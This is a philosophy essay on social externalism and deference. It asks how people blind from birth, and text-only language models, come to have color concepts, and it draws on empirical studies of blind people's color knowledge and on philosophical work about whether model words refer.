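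This is a fair account of the argument in Burge's 1979 paper. But Putnam also says that for a word like "gold", only "the sociolinguistic state of the collective linguistic body" fixes what it applies to, which concerns more than finding things out. In a later paper that Engelhardt quotes, Burge describes a network of speakers held together by "patterns of deference". Perhaps deference helps settle what a word means in a community even though no individual has to defer to use it. Cappelen and Deutsch's examples are about individuals, so they don't rule this out.

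### Whether Burge's cases show any social content

Cappelen and Deutsch keep social externalism but drop deference. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, denies that Burge's cases support social externalism. Pitt takes Burge to assume that belief reports that are natural to make are literally true, other things being equal. On this reading, Burge infers that because it is natural to say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, the patient does believe it, and so the community's use of the word helps determine what he thinks.

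Pitt's counterexample is Marge, who says that counting a diamond's faucets shows how good it is. We would naturally say that Marge believes diamonds have faucets, though nobody seriously thinks she believes this. She was thinking about facets and used the wrong word. Pitt concludes that a report can be natural without being literally true, and that Burge's reports may be like this.

Marge's case does show that naturalness is not enough. But another word, "facets", expresses what she had in mind, and once she understood her mistake she would presumably say she had been right about diamonds all along. The patient doesn't say he was right about his thigh. The blind woman is even less like Marge, because there is no other word she could have confused with "red".

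Pitt also objects that Burge's reports are uncharitable. If arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints, then on Burge's reports the patient has an incoherent belief. Since such mistakes are common, most people would turn out to have many incoherent beliefs. This objection doesn't apply to the woman's remark, which is coherent and true. It would apply only to a blind speaker who had got something wrong about the concept itself.

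Pitt rejects social content but still thinks people can have concepts of experiences they haven't had. After many conversations with a woman born without a sense of smell, he decided that she grasped the concept of olfactory experience just as he did. She didn't know what lavender smells like, but Pitt thinks such knowledge isn't conceptual. His position is therefore close to Ball's view of what Mary lacks, though he doesn't rely on deference. His example, however, concerns smelling in general. Someone can explain in words how smelling differs from hearing, but it is harder to explain how seeing red differs from seeing green without mentioning red and green things or the people who see them. A blind speaker therefore seems to depend more on her community for her concept of a particular color experience than for a general concept of seeing.

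### The authorities on red and on seeing red

Botanists are the authorities on elms, but even in such cases it is hard to say exactly who qualifies. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that a leading authority on arthritis might speak only Mandarin, and it would be strange if she helped to settle the meaning of an English word. A linguist who knows all about the word "arthritis" might know no medicine. An English-speaking specialist might use a Latin term at work and be careless with the ordinary one. If the authorities are the specialists who use the word correctly, then something other than their use must already determine what is correct.

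The color red seems to need no specialists. Anyone with normal color vision can see that a fire engine is red, and when people disagree about a reddish orange, they look again or ask somebody else to look. Recanati distinguishes two kinds of reliance on others. He can't tell an elm from a beech, so he relies on others even to pick out examples. Everyone can pick out water, and people rely on chemists only to say what it is made of. The blind woman relies on sighted people for "red" the way Recanati relies on others for "elm". If sighted people rely on color scientists at all, they do so the way everyone relies on chemists for "water".

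Vision scientists have a better claim to authority over the state of seeing red, and can sometimes correct a person's own report of being in it. A man with red-green color blindness might say that he is seeing red at a traffic light because he knows that the top lamp means stop. A scientist who had tested his eyes could tell him that he is not in the state most people are in when they look at that lamp. The scientist doesn't need to have been in that state himself. The color scientist Knut Nordby was color-blind, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* compares his predicament to Mary's.

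But to find out which states of the eye and brain go with seeing red, scientists first had to rely on what people said they saw and how they matched and sorted colors. Nordby's authority therefore rests partly on that of people who see red. Botanists don't need such reports to identify elms.

That may make people with normal color vision seem to be the authorities, at least on what it is like to see red, but none of them can compare their own experience with anyone else's. Even Alice, who trusted Bob's judgment of her experience in the gallery, had to assume that his experience was like hers.

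### Spectrum inversion

Block thinks that this assumption could be false in a way that ordinary conversation would not reveal. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, he distinguishes an innocuous kind of spectrum inversion, which Wittgenstein accepted as possible, from a dangerous kind, which Wittgenstein rejected. In the innocuous kind, a person's own color experiences swap, and he notices and says so. In the dangerous kind, red things have always given one person the sort of experience that green things give another, although both learned to call fire engines red. Block argues that the dangerous kind is possible too. He calls it dangerous because it supports the existence of qualia, by which he means contents of experience that natural language can't fully capture.

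If he is right, the blind woman has a problem, because two sighted friends who use color words in the same way might still differ in what it is like for them to see red. She could defer to just one of them, as Ball's imagined reader defers to Block about "Q", but then she would no longer be relying on the common language.

Some philosophers deny that the dangerous kind of inversion is possible. According to *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, John Canfield replied to Block in 2009 that Block presupposes the claims about qualia he is meant to be defending. Others appeal to differences between the colors. In *An Argument against Spectrum Inversion*, Sundström gives the example of orange, which looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while red doesn't look like a mixture of any two colors. If someone's experiences of red and orange were swapped, fire engines would look mixed to him and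 carrots wouldn't, and he might say so. This example doesn't count against a swap of red and green, since neither looks like a mixture. Block also says that his argument doesn't require an inversion that leaves behavior exactly the same.

A better reply for the social externalist is that inversion is possible, but its mere possibility doesn't prevent public words from referring to experiences. In 1750 nobody could have ruled out that the liquids called "water" in London and Paris were different substances, but they were the same, so the word referred to that substance. Similarly, if red things give nearly everyone much the same experience, "what it is like to see red" can refer to that experience even though nobody can check. The blind woman can then refer to it by using the phrase as others do.

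The reply depends on people's experiences being alike. There is some reason to doubt that they are, since even among people with normal color vision, the ratio of two of the three types of cone cell ranges from about 1:1 to 16:1. But people with very different eyes may still have similar experiences, and small differences would make the phrase imprecise without making it useless. Large and common differences would be a serious problem, because there might then be no single experience of seeing red for blind or sighted people to talk about.

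So there are authorities of a sort on the color and the state, but there may be none on what it is like to see red. That would matter most if the woman's words could refer only through someone who can check. Cappelen and Deutsch's examples suggest that her words don't need such a person, since people talk about being tall even though there are no experts on it.

### Power over words, and what "see" means

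Engelhardt thinks Putnam describes speakers as more cooperative than they are. In the usual examples, people who know less rely on people who know more, and Engelhardt argues that philosophers have wrongly assumed that deference always works this way.

His clearest counterexample is legal. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that for tax purposes tomatoes were vegetables. Botanists might have known far more about tomatoes and argued much better, and the justices might even have taken bribes, but the legal word "fruit" would still have excluded tomatoes, because the Court had the power to decide. (In the European Union, carrots count as fruit for some legal purposes.)

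Engelhardt argues that social power works in a similar way. He points to men who explain things to women who know more about the subject, including men who have corrected female gynecologists about the word "vagina". He takes this as evidence of a norm that lets men correct women, and white people correct people who aren't white, about almost any word. He thinks authority over a word belongs to those whose corrections the community's norms support, so he concludes that socially dominant speakers have authority over most English words.

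The legal example is convincing, but this further step is not. If those men had authority over the word "vagina", it would mean what they said it meant, and the gynecologists would be the ones making a mistake. But Engelhardt describes such men as acting as if they knew better when they don't, which implies that the men are mistaken. His examples show that people can have the power to correct others without having earned it. Burge also mentions the power and status of speakers, but he treats their influence as a departure from the normal case.

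Sighted people have this sort of power over blind people, if only because there are so many more of them. Suppose the blind woman says she saw a film last night, which she followed with an audio description, and a sighted friend tells her that she didn't really see it. He may think he is correcting her as the doctor corrected Burge's patient. But English speakers commonly use "see a film" for going to one and following it, and she knows this as well as he does. If he ignores her because he assumes that blind people can't know what "see" means, this would be what the philosopher Podosky calls metalinguistic injustice, in which prejudice gives one speaker illegitimate control over what words mean in a conversation. Telling her that scarlet is a kind of red would not be an injustice.

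She has less say about "seeing red". She can have views about whether a person can see red in a dream, or whether someone who sorts colors correctly but reports no experience is seeing red. Sighted people have no automatic advantage over her on such questions, and a blind vision scientist might have more authority than most of them. But she can't look at a new shade and help decide whether it is close enough to red that seeing it counts as seeing red.

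Some blind people use devices that turn camera images into patterns of touch or sound. Sighted people cannot settle by consulting their own experience whether using such a device counts as seeing. They have reason to defer to the blind users, who know what using one is like.

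## What blind people and text-only models learn about color from language

A blind woman's word "red" can apply to red things even if she knows almost nothing about color, provided that sighted people's use of the word determines what hers applies to. But many blind people know a good deal about color. They have heard some of it from other people, such as that bananas are yellow, and they can work out some of it themselves. For example, a person who knows what stop signs are for can conclude that they should all be the same color. Many also know how colors compare, for example that red is nearer to orange than to green. Psychologists have studied this knowledge since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently begun to ask how much of it a language model can get from text.

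### A blind child's use of "look" and "green"

Locke thought that a blind man who learned to call marigolds yellow might suppose that "yellow" meant their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) contrasts this with Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 report on a blind girl called Kelli. At four, Kelli knew that physical things have colors and mental things don't, and that people can perceive colors only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

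Kelli adapted "look" to her own senses, using it to mean exploring something with her hands. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upward. She didn't adapt color words in the same way, for example by taking "green" to mean the feel of grass. This suggests that even at four she was trying to use color words for whatever sighted people use them for, though we can't tell from one child how common this is.

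Blind adults also draw fine distinctions between ways of seeing. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) had blind and sighted adults judge how similar the meanings of various verbs were, and the two groups largely agreed. According to Kim and colleagues, both groups distinguished verbs of seeing by duration and intensity, so that staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief. Both also distinguished a flash, which is intense and intermittent, from a glow, which is faint and steady. A blind person can understand these distinctions partly from her own experience, because sounds and touches also vary in duration and intensity, but nothing in touch or hearing differs in the way that seeing red differs from seeing green.

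The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* describes a brain-imaging study of how blind people think about other people's seeing. While in a scanner, blind and sighted participants heard short stories about characters who saw or heard something, such as a message from a friend. In both groups, the brain processed stories about seeing differently from stories about hearing, and the blind participants' neural representations of seeing were no different from the sighted participants'. This is evidence that blind and sighted people have much the same understanding of seeing as a way of finding things out. It doesn't show whether they have the same concept of seeing a particular color.

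### Facts about the colors of things

Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people learn what things look like mainly by remembering descriptions. They compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color.

The first two columns of figures below show the typical correlation between one person's piles and those of the sighted group, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how uniformly sighted people described their own piles, on an index that rises when they use few words and agree on them.

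| Sorting by | Sighted person and sighted group | Blind person and sighted group | Uniformity of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | .60 | .46 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .74 | .44 | .17 |
| Color | .53 | .12 | .47 |

Sighted participants consistently sorted the animals into color piles such as white (polar bears, sheep and swans), pink (pigs and flamingos) and gray. The blind participants' color piles showed no such groups, and every blind participant's color sorting differed detectably from the sighted group's. This would be surprising if blind people learned appearances mainly from descriptions, because color is the easiest of the three to describe. Ninety percent of the sighted participants used the same few color labels for their piles, but their descriptions of shapes were long and varied from person to person.

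Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differed most in shape, most blind participants chose the gorilla, which is the least closely related to the other two, while most sighted participants chose the wolf. Such inferences help little with color, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

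This still doesn't explain why blind people don't remember that polar bears are white. One possible explanation, from Locke, is that a blind person may find the fact harder to remember because she can connect the word "white" only with other words, whereas a sighted person can connect it with her memories of white things. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out. Another possibility is that sighted people's talk doesn't convey such facts well. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued along these lines in a reply to Kim and colleagues, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. If they are right, the problem may be what blind people hear rather than how they understand it.

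Blind people seem to know more about the colors of food. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that in a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could correctly name the colors of fruits and vegetables. But they didn't use color when they sorted fruits and vegetables into groups. Kim and colleagues add that even blind people who know that bananas are yellow give color less weight than sighted people do when they judge how similar two objects are.

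### Working out why things have their colors

A second study by Kim, Bedny and other colleagues, published in 2021, found much more agreement about why things have the colors they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments, which involved 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people.

In the first experiment, participants named common colors for 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Participants also judged whether two objects of the same kind would probably have the same color, and the two groups answered similarly. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but thought two books, whose color serves no purpose, were less likely to match.

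The second experiment used invented objects, so that blind participants couldn't rely on facts they had heard, such as that stop signs are always red. Participants imagined discovering a civilization on a remote island, where people used green "Enly" gems for power and yellow "Kanpas" to spray odorless chemicals in their homes. Participants then judged how likely the next object of the same kind was to be the same color. Both groups again expected more consistency from natural objects and from artifacts whose color had a function. They must have worked this out from general beliefs about why things have colors.

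In the third experiment, researchers asked participants for these reasons directly, with questions such as why carrots are orange. For natural objects, about a third of each group said the object just is that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artifacts whose color has a function, about half of each group mentioned convention, and about a quarter said the color made the object easier to see.

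Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended this work to the number of colors an object has, which people seldom mention. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colors each of 60 artifacts has. The artifacts were paired by similar shape, and in each pair, having many colors helped one object serve its purpose but didn't help the other. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers.

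Blind and sighted participants both estimated more colors for objects that benefit from having many, and the effect was the same size in both groups. A separate group rated how much having many colors would help each object serve its purpose, and these ratings predicted the blind group's average estimates (a correlation of .82) almost as well as the sighted group's (.84). Individual blind participants' estimates correlated .59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with .72 for individual sighted participants.

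The participants' explanations suggest that sighted and blind people reached similar answers in different ways. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that they are for children and that colors get a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues also found that sighted people agreed more closely with each other than with blind people about the difference within each pair, perhaps because sighted people partly relied on what they had seen.

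So blind people understand well what colors are for and why they vary. But most of these questions are about color in general. Someone can work out that all stop signs should have the same color without knowing which color it is, and the answer about Enly gems would presumably be the same if the gems were purple. Knowing what distinguishes red from green requires more than this.

### How colors are related

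Red differs from green partly in its relations to other colors, and some blind people know many of these relations. In 1992, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared how blind, color-blind and normally sighted people judged the similarity of colors. The blind participants distinguished warm colors, such as red and orange, from cool ones, such as blue and green. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) cites this result along with studies by Marmor (1978) and Saysani and colleagues (2018), which used multidimensional scaling to turn similarity ratings into a map where similar colors lie close together. For some blind participants, the map resembled the color wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red.

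A person who knows this arrangement can do more than repeat what she has heard. Even if she has never heard anyone compare orange with purple, she can tell that both are nearer to red than green is. It was hardest to say whether blind people could master this aspect of color concepts, and the evidence suggests that some can do it well while others can't.

People also associate colors with nonvisual qualities. Saysani and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to rate nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, happy to sad and unripe to ripe. Many of the blind participants' ratings resembled those of the sighted, who tended to rate red as hot and aggressive and blue as cold. But the blind participants agreed less with one another than the sighted did (.35 versus .49 on a measure of agreement).

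*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who have been blind since early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Parents probably don't explain this to their children. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that color-blind people associate colors with much the same emotions as other people do, whether they see patches of color or only read the names. Even sighted people may learn some of their color associations from talking about colors rather than from looking at them.

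### How text could teach these associations

Van Paridon and colleagues tested whether word use carries enough information to teach someone that blue is cold. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, called a word embedding. A program learns these numbers from a large collection of text, giving similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts.

To find out how hot or cold "blue" is in these terms, the researchers subtracted the list for "cold" from the list for "hot". The result is a direction that runs from cold to hot. They then measured how closely the list for "blue" points in that direction:

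score of "blue" from cold to hot = cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions, so a lower score means blue is nearer to cold.

The researchers compared such scores with the ratings that Saysani and colleagues had collected. With embeddings trained on fiction, an increase of one standard deviation in the score went with an increase of .68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and .46 in blind people's. Fiction predicted the ratings better than transcripts of speech or a much larger collection of web pages did, perhaps because novelists often write that someone is green with jealousy or blue with cold.

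If blind people learn these associations from language and sighted people learn them partly by looking, we might have expected language to predict blind people's ratings better. A later analysis in van Paridon and Lupyan's *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, with 130 more sighted participants, found a smaller gap, of .40 to .33. The difference may not mean much, because there were only 12 blind participants and their ratings varied a lot. Text clearly contains the associations, but this doesn't prove that blind people learned them by tracking which words occur together.

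The researchers also tested which sentences carry the information. They first removed every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives, such as one about lips turning blue with cold. This made almost no difference. They then asked 100 sighted students for a word that went with each pair of color and adjective, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe, and removed every sentence containing a word that at least two students had given. This greatly weakened the associations.

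That comparison is a little unfair, because the first change removed about 1% of the text and the second about 31%. But the amount of text removed can't fully explain the difference, because removing sentences with words close in meaning to the colors and adjectives took out 80% of the text and did less damage. In a further test, only a few of the 1,000 sentences that did most to move "blue" toward "cold" contained more than one of the words "blue", "hot" and "cold". One of the most informative was about cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine. The model seems to have connected colors with adjectives through other words, as "snow" connects white with cold.

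This may help explain why blind people can know that white is cold without knowing that polar bears are white. Talk about snow, ice and winter links white with cold in many ways, and a listener who misses some remarks will hear plenty of others. A particular animal's color is an isolated fact that she may hear only a few times, if at all.

### Color in text-trained models

A language model is trained on far more language than any person could hear or read. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text had learned the structure of color. They used CIELAB, a coordinate system designed so that the distance between two colors roughly reflects how different they look to people. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), they compared similarities inside the models with distances in CIELAB, and trained probes to read color information from the models' internal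 states. They found that the models had captured aspects of the CIELAB arrangement. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025), by Junker, Ali and colleagues, reports that larger models matched it better. It also cites a 2023 study in which models matched human color space moderately well for basic color words but less well for complex or subjective descriptions.

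OpenAI's GPT-4 came much closer to human judgments. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) used a method that tries to match the colors in two sets of similarity judgments, using only how similar each color is to the others in its set. The matching rate between GPT-4 and people with typical color vision was 91.4%. Distances computed from RGB values, the numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to mix, matched people's judgments less well, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been just comparing those numbers. The researchers add that sharing a language and culture with the participants may have helped GPT-4, and that its internal representations of color might still be unlike a person's.

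Color codes may nonetheless give models an advantage over blind people. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that web pages contain codes for exact colors, often near text about the things that have those colors. A model can learn from these codes what shade a web designer used for a sunset, which a blind person won't learn by listening to conversation. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the codes for 71 colors and asked how strongly each went with concepts such as "banana" and "justice", its ratings had an average correlation of .67 with people's. The correlation between two halves of the human group was .93. GPT-4's correlation with people ranged from .08 to .93, depending on the concept.

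GPT-4 isn't an ideal test of what text alone can teach, because it may not have been trained only on text. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as multimodal, able to handle images as well as text, whereas Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text. Given the same task as Hauptman and colleagues' blind and sighted participants, that version also assigned more colors to objects that benefited from them. But its estimates had an average correlation of only .50 with those of individual participants in either group, and it gave an extremely high number for scrapbooking tape.

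Large models do better than blind people on simple facts about color. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, while many blind adults don't say that bananas are yellow. In a 2025 study by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, some smaller models gave "green" as the color of bananas, a mistake that blind people don't seem to make. The apparent reason is that writers mention a banana's color more often when it is unusual. A blind person can take into account that people don't bother to say what everyone knows.

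Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined six models, five of them trained only on text. They compared the similarities between a model's representations of thousands of color descriptions, written by people in various languages, with the similarities between the colors in CIELAB. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2. They were highest in the early and middle layers and fell sharply toward the final layers, where a model predicts the next word. The match between languages was much better, at 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that text-only models learn an arrangement of colors that languages partly share but that corresponds only weakly to how colors look.

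This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4, but several differences could explain it. The six models are small, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Some of the descriptions were also fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night" and "sand love", and a sighted reader would have trouble placing those on a color chart too. The measure also compares whole representations, and a model's representation of "olive oil" presumably has as much to do with cooking as with color, so information about color can be present without dominating the comparison. Loyola and colleagues found that classifiers could identify colors with 96.7% accuracy from the layers that best matched CIELAB.

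Text contains a great deal of information about how colors are related, and large models can use it to give answers close to people's. These measurements don't show whether a model's color words refer to colors.

### How much of this knowledge is deference

When a blind man believes someone who tells him that bananas are yellow, he defers to that person about bananas, not about the word "yellow". Cappelen and Deutsch call this epistemic deference. He can learn something about yellow from the remark only if his word "yellow" already applies to that color, so the number of such facts he knows is a poor measure of how much he defers to others about the word.

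Half of the blind participants in Kim's 2021 study didn't say that bananas were yellow, but they still seem to mean yellow by "yellow". They just didn't know, or didn't think of, the usual color of bananas. If a blind man's word referred to whatever color fit a description he had in mind, such as "the color of bananas and lemons", then an error in the description would leave him talking about a different color, or about none. Since he still seems to be talking about yellow, something else must connect his word with the color, and his relations to other speakers are the obvious candidate.

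Working out an explanation isn't deference in either sense. The participants who predicted the color of the next Enly gem had no one else's answer to rely on, and a blind man who thinks fairy tale books have many colors can defend this against a sighted person who disagrees. He learned some of his premises from other people, but sighted people also learned much of what they know about children and publishers from others. He may still defer to others about what "green" and "yellow" apply to while he reasons about why things have those colors.

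Knowledge of how colors are related is harder to classify. A blind woman who has memorized that red is near orange is relying on testimony. If she has instead gradually picked this up from thousands of remarks about fires, sunsets and tomatoes, she isn't taking anyone's word for it. She still depends on sighted people, because they wouldn't talk about colors as they do if they couldn't see them. But learning from how people talk is different from deferring to them about what her words apply to.

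To find out whether a blind person defers to sighted people about color words, one would have to see how she responds when they correct her. Suppose she places purple between green and yellow, and several sighted friends tell her that it belongs between blue and red. If she says that she was wrong about purple, rather than that she means something else by the word, she is responding like Burge's patient. The experiments record people's answers but not how they respond to correction, so they provide little direct evidence about deference. They do show that many blind people know much more about color than Putnam knew about elms, but someone can know a lot about a thing and still defer to others about how to use its name.

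### Why the same answers don't show the same concept

A blind woman and a sighted woman might arrange the colors in exactly the same way. Ball, Alter and Chalmers disagree about which concepts the two women would be using and how well each had mastered them, but all three could expect this result, so it wouldn't help us choose between their views.

Because the tests use words, a person can say whether red is more like orange or blue without being able to recognize, imagine or remember red. A sighted woman may answer by imagining the colors, but she could also rely on what she has heard, as color-blind people probably do when they associate colors with emotions. Her answer alone doesn't show which she did.

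Asking people how they reached an answer doesn't settle the matter either. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, its explanation began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The model had presumably never seen an instruction manual, but it produced the kind of explanation a sighted person gives. Blind people's explanations are much better evidence of how they think, but people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer.

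A blind woman might know how similar every color is to every other and still not know what any of them looks like, unless, as some theories of quality space suggest, a color experience's place among the others is enough to identify it. If two arrangements of experiences had the same pattern of similarities, her answers about similarity would fit both equally well.

Poor performance doesn't show that the concepts are different, either. Blind participants sorted animals by color very differently from sighted ones, but so might a sighted child who had never seen a polar bear or a flamingo. She would have the concept WHITE but not know which animals are white. Similarly, the blind participants may have had the same concepts as the sighted ones but different conceptions of the colors or the animals.

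Even a test without words wouldn't settle the question. Suppose a woman who had known the whole color wheel for years gained her sight and couldn't tell which of two unlabeled patches was red. Ball and Alter could still say that she had the concept of seeing red all along but couldn't yet apply it by looking.

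## Whether text-trained models defer to human speakers

A language model trained only on text depends on other speakers for its word "red" even more than a woman blind from birth does. She can hold a tomato while someone tells her its color, and she can ask what scarlet is. The model has only sentences people have written. If a thinker can get a concept by relying on people who already have it, this dependence might be enough to give the model the concept of red. But dependence alone does not amount to deference, since a tape recorder also depends on speakers for its words and does not defer to them.

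### Butlin on chatbots and GPT-3

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) asked whether machines could have the concepts needed to understand human language. He compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with an imagined medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Both deal with the world only through text. Butlin concluded that the chatbot could share our concepts but GPT-3 could not.

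Butlin's reason is that the two systems have different jobs. He holds that an internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, and that the parts of a system get their functions from the job of the whole. The chatbot's job is to reach a correct diagnosis. It would most likely do this by building up a record of the patient's condition, for instance that she has a red patch of skin on her calf, and the record would help only if it was accurate. So parts of the record would represent skin and redness. GPT-3's job is to continue a text in a likely way, and he thinks it needs only information about words to do this.

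GPT-3 got 64.3% of the questions right on one trivia test. If it correctly answers that Richard I was king of England immediately before John, Butlin says it might represent only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers this explanation partly because he expects GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too. He also denies that people gave GPT-3 a new function of the relevant kind when they began to ask it questions because, in his view, only the functions that guided its makers count, and they trained it to predict words.

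This is the weakest part of Butlin's argument. By his own principle, a system represents whatever it must track to do its job, and tracking who succeeded whom might be a good way to predict sentences about kings. Butlin can reply that GPT-3 tracks only patterns among sentences, but that is a claim about how GPT-3 works inside, and we can't infer it from GPT-3's job alone.

Having a concept of redness also takes more than representing it. Butlin adds the philosopher Gareth Evans's condition that anyone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that her skin is green and that the plant is red. A good medical chatbot would probably meet this condition, since patients report symptoms in unusual combinations. It would also need to consider possibilities that the patient hasn't mentioned, such as that her rash is shingles.

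Butlin brings in social externalism only at this point, to explain why the chatbot's concepts would be the same as ours. He considers three accounts of how people share concepts through language and argues that each applies to the chatbot. On the most familiar account, people defer to experts, which he thinks requires being disposed to change how they use a concept to match how the experts use it. He imagines a chatbot that has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin. A patient has a rash from a marker pen, the chatbot calls the pen mark a tattoo, and the patient corrects it. A well-designed chatbot would then change how it used the word, because ignoring other people's usage would make it worse at its job.

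On the second account, from Schroeter and Schroeter, people share a concept when they take it for granted that their own thoughts and other people's words are about the same thing. The chatbot would normally treat a patient's word "shingles" this way. The third account comes from Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, who think that a concept refers to what the thinker uses it to track, and that other people's remarks can be instruments for tracking it. The chatbot could track headaches by registering one whenever a patient reports one.

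Butlin treats the chatbot's lack of perception as a form of incomplete understanding, like the arthritis patient's, though he admits it is an odd form. The patient had felt arthritis but had a false belief about it, whereas the chatbot might know everything in the textbooks about headaches without ever having had one. Byrne would object that deference can make up for an unmet condition only when a thinker comes close to meeting it, and a chatbot doesn't come close to having felt a headache.

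For RED, Butlin relies on Ball's argument that Mary has the ordinary concept in her room. If Ball is wrong and sighted people have a further concept that requires experience, Butlin concedes that a chatbot can't have that one. But it could still have the concept that Mary expresses with "red", and he thinks this would be enough to understand a sentence like "Rashes are typically red." He compares the chatbot to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and certainly understood English. (Keller lost her sight at nineteen months, so people blind from birth are a better comparison.)

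Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, summarize Butlin as holding that externalism shows that chatbots' words refer but that language models' words don't. His own argument is slightly different. He rules out GPT-3 before he discusses social externalism, because he thinks it has no representations of things outside language for a community to influence. He is also asking about concepts, and a word might refer even if the system that produced it had no concepts.

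### What has changed since GPT-3

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes two stages of training that now follow text prediction. Developers first train the model to follow instructions, since otherwise it might respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. They then use people's feedback on its answers to make it more helpful, honest and harmless.

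These stages matter on Butlin's view because they can give a model new functions. *AI assertion*, his later paper with Emanuel Viebahn, still denies that the outputs of a model trained only to predict text have the function of describing anything. But it treats models that developers have also trained for correctness as a separate case, and the outputs of these models may have that function. Today's chatbots are language models with this kind of further training, so Butlin's two examples have largely become one. His argument against GPT-3 now applies mainly to the unfinished model that the first stage produces.

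A finished chatbot may still fail his test. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of false ones. So the better those people can tell true answers from false ones, the more the model's function is to get things right.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen set concepts aside and ask whether a model's words refer to anything. They compare two cases in which the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" appears. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks that spell it. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to a friend after seeing Peano's name for the first time in a one-sentence article that wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants' tracks aren't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

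Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this answers a common argument against language models, that they receive only strings of symbols and nobody can tell from a symbol's shape what it refers to. The strings come from people who were using them to refer, and a word can inherit its referent from that history even if its user knows nothing about it. A model trained on Luke's article might therefore refer to Peano just as Luke does.

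Whether a model's use of a name refers to anything depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models are more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as her community does. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and warn against demanding more of models than of small children.

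They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. He learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" and the one about Peano. Most people would say he is referring to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require perceiving the world. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we naturally assume he has other ordinary intentions.

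### Training in place of intention

Koch tries to answer the question that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. He assumes that models have no mental states, so they can't form the intention that Kripke requires of anyone who picks up a name. But Koch thinks this intention matters only because it keeps a speaker's later use in line with earlier use, and that a model's design can do the same, since developers build models to use words as people use them in the training texts. He adds that once a word has entered a speaker's vocabulary, it keeps its reference unless she decides to use it differently. A model without intentions can't make that decision, so its words keep their reference.

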